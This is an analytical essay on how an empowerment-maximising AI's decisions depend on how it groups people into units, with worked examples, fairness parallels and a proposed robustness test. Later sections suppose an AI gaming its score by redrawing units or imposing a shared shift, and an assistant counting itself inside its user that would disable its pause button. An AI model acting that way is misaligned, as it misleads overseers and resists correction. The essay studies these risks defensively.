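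These calculations simplify Heitzig and Potham's published rule, which counts attainable goals and penalises unreliable ones. Suppose each outcome of a team's matter is one of Ana's possible goals, and ignore delay. Under Plan B she attains whichever outcome she aims for with probability 1/8. With their preferred exponent of 2, the sum over the eight goals is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, so her power is −3 bits instead of 0. Under Plan C it is −7 bits. Heitzig and Potham rule out negative values by requiring at least one possible goal to hold already in the present state. Adding one such goal raises her power to about 0.17 bits under Plan B and 0.01 under Plan C.

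Either way, an AI that counts persons would no longer be indifferent between Plans B and C. It would prefer B, which gives Ana a better chance of getting what she wants. But that chance is 1/8 whatever number she picks, so I think 0 bits better describes her control.

Empowerment and individual power can also disagree about more than a tie. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' simulations of random one-step worlds, these two measures and a measure of revealed goals were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. Replacing individual power with empowerment in P would therefore probably change some of the AI's choices.

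### A group as "a single organism"

The firm's row in the tables corresponds to a measure that researchers have used to train artificial agents. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define joint empowerment as

max over joint policies of I(all agents' actions; next state | present state)

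They describe it as the agents' collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism" and note that it is an upper bound on the empowerment of each single agent. Under Plan C, for example, nobody can have more than the firm's 7 bits. The sum of the agents' separate scores can exceed this bound, and it reached 28 when everyone else's choices were fixed.

Yang and colleagues tested a joint objective for a user and a bystander that adds two separate scores, so it differs from joint empowerment in van der Heiden's sense. For Ana and Ben under Plan B, the sum is 0 bits if each assumes the other acts at random, while their joint empowerment is 3 bits.

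van der Heiden and colleagues were trying to solve a problem with background behaviour. Agents that train together can come to rely on their partners' habits instead of watching what they do, and then fail when a partner changes. This is a bit like Ana learning to pick the right number for a Ben who always picks 6. The researchers added joint empowerment to the reward for the task itself, in the hope that agents would learn to stay responsive to one another.

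In one experiment, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without being told which one to take. With MADDPG, a standard method that uses all the agents' observations during training, they succeeded in 80.5% of episodes, with a reported collision rate of 53.3%. Adding joint empowerment to the reward raised the success rate to 95.9% and cut the collision rate to 13.3%. Agents that are about to collide have little room to manoeuvre, so their joint empowerment is low and the extra reward steers them away from each other. In one episode, an agent passed up the nearest landmark for one further from its partner.

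A simulation with three cars gave similar results. The collision rate fell from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on roads with obstacles.

The researchers also tried *transfer empowerment*, which measures how much one agent's action could influence another's next action. They calculated it for each pair of agents. In the landmark task, it gave a success rate of 89.9% and a collision rate of 43.3%, better than MADDPG alone but worse than joint empowerment.

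This is good evidence that joint empowerment can help agents coordinate when they already share a task, but it is little evidence about which units an AI should count. The experiments compared training methods, none of which rewarded each agent for its own separate empowerment. The agents also shared a task reward, so none of them would lose when the group gained. In the firm, Ana might lose if it chose an office two hours from her home, and a joint score would not register her loss.

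### Other people as interference

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, keep the agents separate. They use a model from telecommunications called an *interference channel*, in which several senders each try to reach their own receiver and disturb one another's signals. An agent's actions are its signal, its own future state is the receiver, and everyone else's actions are noise. In the simplest case, with one number for each quantity, the agent's control in bits is

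½ log2 [ 1 + own influence / (sensor noise + other agents' influence) ]

If an agent's own influence is 15 times its sensor noise and nobody else interferes, it has ½ log2 (1 + 15) = 2 bits of control. If a neighbour adds interference equal to 4 times the sensor noise, the agent's control falls to ½ log2 (1 + 15/5) = 1 bit.

The program calculates the background behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. Each agent has a limited budget for the size of its actions. For each agent in turn, the program treats the others' current behaviour as noise and finds the mix of actions that gives that agent the most control. It repeats this until no agent can gain by changing only its own mix, which is called a Nash equilibrium. When the agents then decide what to do, however, each chooses the action that would lead to the most control at the next step if all the other agents did nothing.

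Letting the background settle by itself can give more than one answer. Under Plan B, if Ana and Ben both pick at random, each has 0 bits. If Ben always picks 6 while Ana varies her number, Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 0. In both cases, neither can gain by changing alone. An AI that used this method could therefore credit Ana with full control over her team's matter or with none, depending on where its calculation started. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which their own procedure reaches a unique equilibrium, but their model uses continuous signals, and those conditions do not cover sums mod 8.

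In the first experiment, two agents each drove a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the pendulums' tips. When each agent maximised its own control and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon constrained the weaker one. Agents of similar strength could both get their pendulums upright, but each then generally had less control than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. When one agent instead maximised its partner's control, the partner could raise its pendulum in many cases where it would have failed alone.

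The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that tended to turn towards their neighbours' heading. As they lined up, the average agent lost control over its own direction. When every agent also acted to maximise its own control, the flock split into two streams that moved in opposite directions, and average control stayed much higher. In a further run with 100 agents, 99 acted to increase the control of the remaining agent, the leader. The leader's control rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with each other and lost much of their freedom to turn.

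So the choice of whose control to maximise changed what the whole group did. However, Shah and colleagues scored only each individual agent's control over its own angle. They never calculated the joint control of a pair of pendulums or a flock, so the results don't show whether two opposing streams have more of it than an aligned flock.

Their model would also need changes before it could handle the firm. Under Plan C, all four employees are trying to influence one office. This fits the *multiple-access channel* used by Capdepuy and colleagues, in which several senders share a receiver. One sender's action can interfere with the others' or help them, depending on whether the senders have agreed on anything.

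### Who holds the seven bits?

The firm can actually use its 7 bits of control under Plan C. If the four employees agree on office 100, each can pick 25, and they will get office 100 every time. They could do the same for any of the other 127 offices. An AI that counted only each person's control, and treated their colleagues' choices as random, would miss this and might take Plan C away from people who were able to use it.

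Yet the 7 bits don't divide into four shares. If Dev leaves the agreement and picks at random, the other three have 0 bits between them, and the same is true if anyone else leaves. Each person can therefore spoil the plan but can't carry it out alone.

The four people don't need to coordinate for the calculation to give 7 bits. If all four pick at random, every office is equally likely and their four numbers together determine which one they get, so the mutual information is 7 bits. But people who pick at random will get the office they want only one time in 128. To use their joint control, they need a common target and a rule for who picks what. Capdepuy and colleagues make a similar point about a channel that outputs the agents' choice when they agree and the result of a coin toss when they don't. With this channel, two agents can be sure of producing a chosen sequence of results only if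 they coordinate.

Coordination can sometimes also raise the number of bits. In one of their examples, two agents stand side by side in a corridor, and each can step left, step right or stay. Several combinations of moves leave both where they started because the agents block each other. Together they have 2.5 bits if they choose independently and about 2.58 (log2 6) if they coordinate, because coordination lets them reach all six possible arrangements equally often. Coordination adds nothing if they start two tiles apart, because they can't collide, or under Plans A, B and C, because independent random choices already make all the outcomes equally likely.

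How the employees coordinate determines who has the control. They might vote on an office and then pick numbers to match, or they might follow a rule that Ana picks the number of the office and everyone else picks 0. The firm has 7 bits in both cases, but under the rule all 7 are Ana's for as long as the others obey it. An AI that counts persons would find 7 bits for Ana if its background behaviour included the rule, but none if it assumed that her colleagues picked at random. An AI that counts only the firm would give the vote and the rule the same score.

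## How redrawing units raises the score when nobody gains control

Gerrymandering means drawing the boundaries of electoral districts so that one party wins more seats. Suppose 25 people vote in five districts of five, and 9 of them support the Greens. If a mapmaker puts three Greens in each of three districts, the Greens win those districts by three votes to two and take three of the five seats with 36% of the vote. Six of the other 16 voters are in those districts, and the remaining ten win the last two districts by five votes to none. If the mapmaker instead puts two Greens in each of four districts and one in the fifth, the Greens win no seats, even though all 25 people vote the same way under both maps.

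When an AI adds up people's control, the total can change only because the AI has grouped the people differently, even though they and their options stay the same.

### One manager and four employees

Suppose Eve manages Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Each week she picks one of 16 rosters, and the others work the hours it gives them. Eve has 4 bits of control and the others have 0 each. The AI scores this with Heitzig and Potham's aggregation rule, again with ξ = 1 and with empowerment as the measure of each unit's control. The score, P, is −log2 of the sum of 2^(−bits) over the units.

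| Units | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate persons | 4 + 1/16 | −2.02 |
| Eve; Ana with Ben; Chloe with Dev | 2 + 1/16 | −1.04 |
| Eve; the other four together | 1 + 1/16 | −0.09 |
| All five together | 1/16 | 4 |

Counting the four employees as one unit raises the score by almost 2, because the sum then contains one powerless unit instead of four. Merging that unit with Eve raises the score to 4, because no powerless unit remains. In every row, Eve picks the roster and the others have no say in it.

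A plain sum of bits would be 4 in every row. Heitzig and Potham's rule gives each row a different score because it penalises every powerless unit. The same penalty is how the rule protects people with little power.

Merging any two units raises P, whatever the value of ξ. This holds as long as the AI counts the same later states for every unit and makes the same assumptions about everyone outside that unit. A merged group can do anything that either part could do, so it has at least as many bits as the stronger part. Its term in the sum is therefore no larger than the smaller of the two terms it replaces, and the sum falls. So P is lowest when the AI counts every person separately and highest when it counts everybody as one unit.

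Merging units is only loosely like redrawing districts, because a mapmaker usually has to keep the number of districts fixed. But P can also change when the number and size of the units stay the same. Suppose Ana and Ben have 2 independent bits each, Chloe and Dev have 0, and the AI counts two teams of two. If Ana and Ben form one team, the teams have 4 bits and 0 bits, and P is −0.09. If Ana is with Chloe and Ben is with Dev, each team has 2 bits and P is 1. Chloe and Dev still have 0 bits each, but each is now on a team with someone who has 2.

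### What the weakest people lose

The grouping also affects whom the AI helps. When it counts Eve and her employees separately, giving Ana a single bit raises P by 0.19, while giving Eve a fifth bit raises it by 0.01. The AI therefore has 17 times as much reason to help Ana. When it counts all five as one unit, an extra bit raises P by 1 whoever gets it.

Suppose the AI can choose between two ways of running the office. Each person could pick an early or a late shift, which would give everyone 1 bit, or Eve could pick from 64 rosters, which would give her 6 bits and the other four people none. If the AI counts each person separately, the shifts score −1.32 and the rosters score −2.01, so it lets people choose their shifts. If it counts all five people as one unit, the shifts score 5 and the rosters score 6, so it gives the decision to Eve.

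Designers can't prevent this by raising ξ, the parameter that sets how strongly the rule protects the weak. With only one unit, P is ξ times the number of bits, so raising ξ multiplies both scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

Packing people into one unit removes the score's protection against unequal division among them. Suppose Eve keeps her 16 rosters, and the AI can either give each of the four employees 1 bit or give Ana 4 bits and the others nothing. If the AI counts the employees separately, the equal division scores −1.04 and the unequal one −1.64. If it packs the four together, both divisions score 3, so it has no reason to favour either.

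### Maps that reverse a statistic

Geographers' results can depend on how they group places. Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor named this the *modifiable areal unit problem* in 1979. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, divides it into two effects. The *scale effect* comes from merging small areas into larger ones, as the AI did with the employees. The *zoning effect* comes from redrawing the boundaries while keeping roughly the same number of areas, as the AI did when it put Ana with Chloe instead of Ben.

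Both effects can occur without intent to mislead. In Wong's census figures for Washington, D.C., 69% of the population was non-white. Averaging the non-white percentages of census tracts gave 72%, but averaging those of zip codes gave 56%.

Openshaw and Taylor found a correlation of 0.35 between the Republican share of the vote and the share of older residents in the 99 counties of Iowa. Correlations run from −1 (a perfect negative relationship) to 1 (a perfect positive one), with 0 meaning no linear relationship. They then grouped the counties into larger zones in thousands of random ways and recalculated the correlation each time. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a chapter of a later thesis, describes a similar test on the same map, using artificial data with the same initial correlation. In 1,000 random groupings into 45 zones, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.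 With only 10 zones, it ranged from −0.76 to 0.90.

Those figures are for one of the most extreme pairs of variables in the test. Even for that pair, the average correlation with 10 zones was 0.22, and judging by the spread, the correlation stayed positive in about four out of five groupings. A researcher who picked a grouping at random would therefore usually get the direction right, but one who searched all the groupings could report a strong relationship in either direction.

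Real boundaries can have similar effects. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) compared population density with the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote. Across congressional districts, the correlation was close to −1 in Idaho and close to 1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. Idaho's figure is weak evidence because the state has only two districts, and a straight line fits any two points. But the results also varied widely between states when the researchers used counties, whose borders politicians do not currently manipulate. In one of their simulations, a relationship that was negative among individual observations became positive in most groupings.

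This is strong evidence that grouping alone can reverse a statistic. It doesn't show how often grouping would reverse an AI's decision, because P is not a correlation. Merging can raise or lower a correlation in ways that are hard to predict, but it always raises P.

Measures of inequality are a closer parallel. In *A classic that wasn't*, Johnston and Jones describe a 1961 book in which three sociologists measured how concentrated the US population was, using five sizes of area from broad regions down to counties. In general, the smaller the areas, the more concentrated the population appeared. Large areas hide the differences inside them, as a unit of five people hides the difference between Eve and her staff.

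### Mistakes, favourable choices and incentives

An AI could end up with overly large units through an ordinary mistake. A search for Markov blankets might merge people who keep the same hours, or a designer might have the AI plan by department to save computing time. Kenton and colleagues warn that errors in modelling agents can lead to errors in analysing whether a system is safe. With P, every mistaken merge makes the people look better off than they are. A designer who compared several world models and kept the one with the highest score would therefore tend to keep the one with the most mistaken merges, even without knowing it contained any.

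A designer or a firm could also choose the units because they give a good result. Five people can be divided into units in 52 ways, and ten people in 115,975. A company that sells an office assistant could report its effect on the control of "departments", and every number could still be correct. Johnston and Jones quote two geographers who wrote in 1968 that one could in theory get almost any desired value of an index by "tinkering with the size and shape of areal units". A designer who wanted a high P would not need to search, because the largest units always give the highest score.

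The AI itself might raise its score by changing the units. Heitzig and Potham's robot can't do this, because its designer fixes the list of humans. An AI that found its own agents might be able to, if it could choose its world model to raise its score. For example, it might raise the tolerance in its search for Markov blankets until it counted two people as one agent. This would not affect anyone directly, but the AI would then act on the wrong count.

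The AI could also reorganise the people without changing its model. Suppose the five members of the office choose their own shifts, so that P is −1.32. The AI then introduces a rule that everyone works the same shift, which Eve picks. A search for Markov blankets might now count the five as one agent because they always do the same thing, as it did with the solar panels. That agent would have two options, or 1 bit, so P would rise to 1. If each person is counted separately, four people have lost their only choice and P has fallen to −2.17. Even the five people's joint control has dropped from 5 bits to 1.

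This is an inference from the formulas, and researchers have not yet observed the behaviour. In the experiments with assistants that tried to increase someone's control, the researchers fixed the agents in advance, so the assistants could not redraw them. An AI could arrive at the shared shift without intending to deceive anyone, by trying many ways of organising an office and keeping whatever raised the score.

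### When the AI counts itself as part of its user

Suppose Ana has two options (1 bit) and her AI assistant can choose among 64 outcomes (6 bits) that don't depend on her choice. Together they can produce 2 × 64 = 128 combinations, so a unit that contains both has 7 bits. If Ana is the only human the AI counts, P is 1 when the boundary is at her skin and 7 when it includes the assistant, because the AI then counts its own 6 bits as hers.

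This mistake would be easy to make with a personal agent that worked through its user's accounts. If the agent sent email from Ana's address and bought things with her card, the records would list all of it under her name. An AI that learned her boundary from those records could treat the agent's choices as her actions. A causal test might not separate Ana from the agent either, since it merges the human and the robot in the assistance game.

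Ana would still get credit for a useful assistant if the AI kept her boundary at her skin. If the assistant did whatever she told it, she would have 7 bits of control on her own, just as she would control the heating if she could set it by tapping her phone. Including the assistant in her boundary therefore adds only the control that she does not direct. If the AI wrongly assumed that the assistant ignored her, it would credit her with 1 bit, and merging her with the assistant would happen to give the correct total. The AI should correct that assumption instead of changing the boundary.

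The merger would also change what the AI has reason to do. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot that increases a human's power might inadvertently gain even more for itself. In their example, a robot shares its research findings with the human, but only the robot can understand some of them. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if the human's power grows too. In their scheme, the robot's extra power adds nothing to its score. If the robot counted itself as part of the human, findings that only it could use would raise the score as much as those the human could use.

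The AI would also have more reason to resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham's robot may disable its pause button if pausing would reduce the human's power too much. Pausing Ana's assistant cuts her counted control from 7 bits to 1 if the assistant is inside her boundary, but leaves it at 1 bit if the boundary is at her skin. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss this case, but by the logic of their model, an assistant that mistakenly counted itself as part of Ana would be more likely to disable the button, supposedly for her benefit.

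### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

By law, each electoral district elects a representative, so moving a boundary can give a party real power. A partition in an AI's world model has no effect until the AI acts on it. Electoral officials also know who the voters are and can count the same votes under any map, but an AI that has to find the people in its data may have no reliable list of them to check its units against.

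King (1996), in *Why context should not count*, explains why a figure that ignores boundaries is not always better. If redrawing district lines doesn't change how people vote, a party's share of the nationwide vote in US House elections stays the same wherever the lines fall, but the average of its shares in the separate districts can change. Because the elections take place in districts, a researcher studying the effect of the lines needs a figure that responds to them. King compares a figure that doesn't to a bathroom scale that gives the same reading whoever stands on it.

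The plain sum of bits has a similar drawback in Eve's office. It stays at 4 however the AI groups the people, so regrouping can't raise the score in this example. But the sum would also be 4 if Eve had 1 bit and three of her employees had 1 bit each, so an AI that used it would have no reason to shift control from Eve to the four people who have no say.

Another difference is that some groups do act as one. Wong reports that some geographers don't consider the areal unit problem a problem, because different processes operate at different scales and the results ought to differ. Some kinds of control also operate at the scale of a group. Counting the firm rightly credits the four employees under Plan C with their joint control over the choice of office, as long as they can agree on their numbers and keep to the agreement.

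Merging also corrects the count if the AI has mistaken one person for two. Suppose Ana has a work account and a private account, and makes one yes-or-no choice through each. If the AI treats the accounts as two people, it counts two units with 1 bit each, and P is 0. Merging them gives one unit with 2 bits and a P of 2, which is correct because one person makes both choices.

Merging Eve with her staff doesn't correct an error. The AI had already counted all of Eve's options, and her four staff have none to add, so the score rises only because the AI no longer counts them separately. Every merge raises P, so we can't use the rise to tell this case from that of Ana's two accounts. Splitting a unit always lowers the score, but it is still the right correction when the AI has mistaken six cashiers for one person.

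Merging people into one agent can correct one error and introduce another. Suppose Ana's colleagues follow the rule that lets her pick the office. An AI that treats their choices as random misses 7 bits, and counting the firm as one agent restores them. But this also removes Ben, Chloe and Dev from the count, and they have no say in where they will work.

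## Testing whether a decision depends on the units

An AI can test whether a merge affects its decision by scoring each plan under several partitions and checking whether the same plan comes out best every time. It can't tell from a rising score alone whether the merge corrected a mistake or hid a person inside a larger unit.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the decisions of an AI that maximises empowerment depend on the units, though there is reason to think they would. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites work by Jiang in which a learning program's best policy can depend on where its boundary lies. The nearest experiment is in *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), which used a version of empowerment to compare coarse, medium and fine observation. Seventy people worked out how some flasks affected one another, choosing at each step how finely to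 observe them. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose the medium level most often, and those who used it more tended to reach slightly more goals. So the most detailed description isn't always the most useful, but the experiment didn't vary who counted as an agent.

Researchers who check software for geographic discrimination have come closer to the kind of test needed here. *Spatial Fairness* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) recommends repeating each check under several plausible sets of boundaries and reporting how the result varies, because a system can look fair across census tracts and unfair across zip codes. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its method by covering a city with several grids that differ in cell size and alignment. The procedure proposed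 below applies the same idea to units of control. Nobody has yet tried it on a working AI.

### The procedure

1. Fix the list of people. Anyone whom an action removes from the firm stays on the list.
2. Write down the plausible partitions before scoring anything, and include the one that counts each person separately.
3. Use the same later states and the same background behaviour for every partition.
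4. Score every plan under every partition, keeping the partition the same before and after the action.
5. Report which plan is best under each partition and by how much. If the best plan changes, the choice of units is deciding the matter, and people should make that choice openly.

The second step matters because whoever picks the partitions can influence the result. Lettich and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate one earlier method by redrawing boundaries to merge a badly treated area with its well-treated neighbours. The choice can change a finding even without bad intent. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), dividing faces into the usual four skin-tone groups revealed discrimination against one group, while dividing them into four groups computed from data revealed discrimination against two.

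The fourth step stops an AI from raising its score just by changing how it divides agents into units. When Eve's office moved to a single shared shift, the score rose only because the AI counted five units before the change and one after it. If the AI uses either partition both before and after the change, the score falls.

### The three plans under the test

For the four-person firm, the best plan is A when the AI counts persons, B when it counts teams and C when it counts the whole firm, so the decision depends on the units. If the firm still needs an answer, the AI could pick the plan whose lowest score across the partitions is highest. It could instead calculate how far each plan falls short of the best plan under each partition, and pick the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

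| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall when counting persons (best score 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shortfall when counting teams (best score 6) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Shortfall when counting the firm (best score 7) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules lead to Plan A. Plan A is also best under 13 of the 15 ways to divide four people into units, but that count means little because nobody would propose most of these groupings, such as pairing Ana with Chloe and Ben with Dev.

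The worst-case rule is less neutral than it looks because it amounts to counting each person separately. Heitzig and Potham's score is always lowest when the AI counts people this way, and so are the plain sums in this example. An AI that uses the rule will therefore overlook joint control, just as it would if it were told to count each person separately.

The shortfall rule gives joint control more weight, but its answer is less stable. If Plan C offered 512 offices instead of 128, the firm would have 9 bits under that plan. The largest shortfalls under Plans A, B and C would become 5, 4 and 6, and the AI would choose Plan B. If Plan C were not available, the AI would choose Plan A, so someone could change the decision by adding an option that the AI then rejects. With more than 4,096 offices, the AI would choose Plan C.

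The two rules also disagree if the AI uses Heitzig and Potham's aggregation rule with ξ = 1 instead of the plain sum. The worst-case rule still leads to Plan A, but the largest shortfalls are now 3, 1 and 3, which favours Plan B.

A decision can also pass the test for a bad reason. If the AI treats everyone else's choices as fixed and known, it double-counts joint control, and Plan C ranks first under all three partitions. Changing the partition doesn't reveal this mistake, so the AI should repeat the whole test with different assumptions about how others behave.

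Heitzig and Potham mention that their score could also be used to forbid any action that would reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. One could extend this rule to forbid actions that lower the score under any listed partition. That would block the shared shift in Eve's office. But with the plain sums for the four-person firm, every switch between plans lowers at least one of the three totals, so the firm would have to keep whichever plan it already had.

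### Measuring every group

The footnote on collective power suggests that we could avoid choosing a partition by measuring every possible group. Each of the four people is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 groups, excluding the empty one. As before, everyone outside the group acts at random.

Under Plan A, Ana's yes-or-no matter gives 1 bit to every group that includes her. The other three people can each be in or out, so there are 8 such groups. The same is true for each of the four people, so the total is 4 × 8 = 32 bits. Under Plan B, a team's 3 bits count only for groups that contain both of its members. Each team has 4 such groups, so the total is 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 bits. Under Plan C, only the group of all four has any control, and the total is 7 bits.

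In general, a matter that needs m particular people out of n to settle it counts 2^(n − m) times. The four people can settle only 4 bits' worth of matters between them, so the 32 bits are not an amount of control that anybody has. The total is a weighted sum that gives the most weight to what people can do alone, and the weighting becomes extreme as the firm grows. In a firm of 30 people, a matter that one person can settle alone would count more than 500 million times as much as one that needs everybody.

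Even in a small firm, a large enough joint matter can still determine which plan wins. Suppose Plan C covered 33 company policies instead of one office. Everyone votes yes or no on each policy, and it passes if the number of yes votes is odd. The firm would have 33 bits and no smaller group would have any, so Plan C would beat Plan A by 33 to 32. The worst-case rule would still lead to Plan A, because Plan C gives nobody any control alone.

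Applying Heitzig and Potham's aggregation rule to the 15 groups also prevents this. With ξ = 1, Plans A, B and C score about −2.02, −3.13 and −3.81. Under Plan C, only the whole firm has any bits. The other 14 groups each contribute a term of 1, and these terms keep the score from rising above −3.81 however many bits the firm has.

The main practical obstacle is the number of groups, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for n agents. Researchers already limit much smaller calculations. The method of Shah and colleagues measures only individuals, and the computation in each round grows with the square of their number. Van der Heiden and colleagues adopted joint empowerment partly because the computation needed to measure each agent's influence on every other agent would grow too quickly, although thirty agents form only 435 pairs.

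An AI might not need to list every group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) faced a similar problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, where they wanted to check whether a program treats every subgroup of a population fairly but there were too many subgroups to check one by one. They proved that the check is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simply defined subgroups. They then set up a game in which one player proposes a decision rule and the other searches for the subgroup it treats worst. Using fast approximate methods for the search, they got useful results on real data with 18 protected attributes. An AI could likewise search for the group that would lose the most control under a plan, though we don't yet know whether the approximations would work as well for empowerment.

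### Four choices of unit

| What the AI counts | What this protects | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Persons only | Each person's own options | Control that people have only together |
| Persons plus named groups | Also the joint control of the listed groups | Groups that nobody listed |
| Every group | Joint control wherever it occurs | Whether a group could ever coordinate |
| Boundaries people endorse | The tools and memberships that people regard as their own | People who can't answer freely |

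The best argument for counting persons is that the count then registers each person's loss of control. If Ana loses an option, her entry falls, whatever happens to her team.

The case against it is that an AI could abolish joint control without lowering its score. If the four employees chose their office together under Plan C and the AI took over the decision, each person would have 0 bits before and after. Belikov also notes that agents who each maximise their own empowerment don't automatically maximise their joint empowerment.

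The choice of units can determine whether an AI keeps a vote or abolishes it. Suppose Eve and her four employees have to settle a yes-or-no question. If Eve decides alone, she has 1 bit and the others have none. If all five vote, and we assume for each person that the other four vote at random, that person's side wins 11 times in 16. This gives each person about 0.10 bits, or 0.52 bits in total, so an AI maximizing the sum of individual bits would abolish the vote and let Eve decide. Applying Heitzig and Potham's aggregation rule to the same individual bits gives the same result unless ξ is above about 2.5. Adding up the bits of all 31 groups of one or more people favors the vote instead, with about 21 bits compared with 16 if Eve decides alone, because any three people who agree can win a vote.

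The problem arises partly from using empowerment to measure individual control. Heitzig and Potham's own measure of individual power favours the vote even with ξ = 1, because it gives people lower scores when they don't control the outcome. But it doesn't account for joint control in general, since it still assigns each person almost no power under Plan C.

Adding named groups to the list of persons still counts every person and also credits some joint control. These units overlap, so they no longer form a partition. When the four persons, two teams and the firm are all counted, the plain totals are 12, 12 and 7 bits, and the AI would have no preference between Plans A and B. The weakness is that somebody has to name the groups. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a program that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks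 fair by gender and by race, yet it rejects every black woman. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making software fair often leave gaps of this kind. Similarly, a list of teams would miss two colleagues from different teams who cover for each other when a child is ill.

Counting every group would include those two, but it would also include pairs who have never met and credit them with joint control they have no means of using. An AI also couldn't promise that no group would ever lose control. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect program is unfair to the group made up of everyone it misjudged. Similarly, any plan that reduces anyone's control takes control from the group made up of everyone who loses by it.

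The designer could instead ask people where their own boundaries lie. Ana could say that the phone holding her diary is part of her but the flatmate's heating timer isn't, and Ben could say whether he regards his team as acting for him. Saxena and colleagues recommend consulting the people a system affects, and they object to methods that blur the boundaries of areas such as school districts. A poor family can make sacrifices to move into a better district only if it knows where the district ends. Clear units would likewise let employees see what the AI counts as theirs and object to it.

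But Ana might endorse whatever boundary her employer preferred, and some people can't answer at all. An AI that asked the questions itself could also steer people towards answers that raised its score, so someone else should collect the answers before the AI acts. Even a sincere answer can make the count wrong. Ana may regard her AI assistant as part of herself even though it makes most of its decisions without her.

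### Signs of trouble

Designers should be suspicious if the number of units changes after an action even though nobody has joined or left. They can recalculate the scores from before and after the action, using the old partition for both and then the new partition for both. If the gain appears only when the partition changes between the two scores, it comes from the regrouping.

A merged unit that contains someone with no options is another warning sign, but it needs a further check, because the firm's joint control under Plan C is real even though nobody has any alone. The designer can treat one member's choices as random and see how much control the rest of the unit keeps. Under Plan C the rest keep none, so everyone contributes. In the unit that combines Eve with her staff, treating Ana's choices as random leaves all 4 bits in place, which shows that she has no control despite the unit's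 score. The check does not catch every problem. If the employees follow a rule that lets Ana choose the office, each of them still seems to contribute 7 bits, because any of them could break the rule.

An AI's own actuators, the parts through which it acts, should not lie inside a human's boundary. In the work of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, where they never do, a person's empowerment over T steps can't exceed

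T × log2(number of actions open to the person at each step)

If Ana has two possible actions and one step, her score can be at most 1 bit. A score of 7 bits shows that the AI has counted somebody else's actions as hers, in this case its own. This limit is much less useful for someone who can type, because a message of 100 letters allows about 470 bits. In that case the designer can move the AI outside Ana's boundary, recalculate the score, and check where any lost bits came from.

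Finally, the result may depend on a technical setting, such as the tolerance that decided whether the two workers with the shared calendar were one agent or two. The way a program sorts measurements into states can matter just as much. *Empowerment*, the introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, gives the example of rounding to whole numbers, which makes 0.6 and 1.4 the same state but 1.4 and 1.6 different ones. If the states are too fine for the amount of data, every action seems to have a different outcome, and every situation gets the highest possible score. How far ahead the AI looks can also matter. In one of Tsiokos's simulations, switching a protocol on or off affected empowerment only when the calculation covered at least two steps. A designer should therefore repeat the test across a range of these settings, and treat the choice as undecided if a plan wins only within a narrow part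 of that range.
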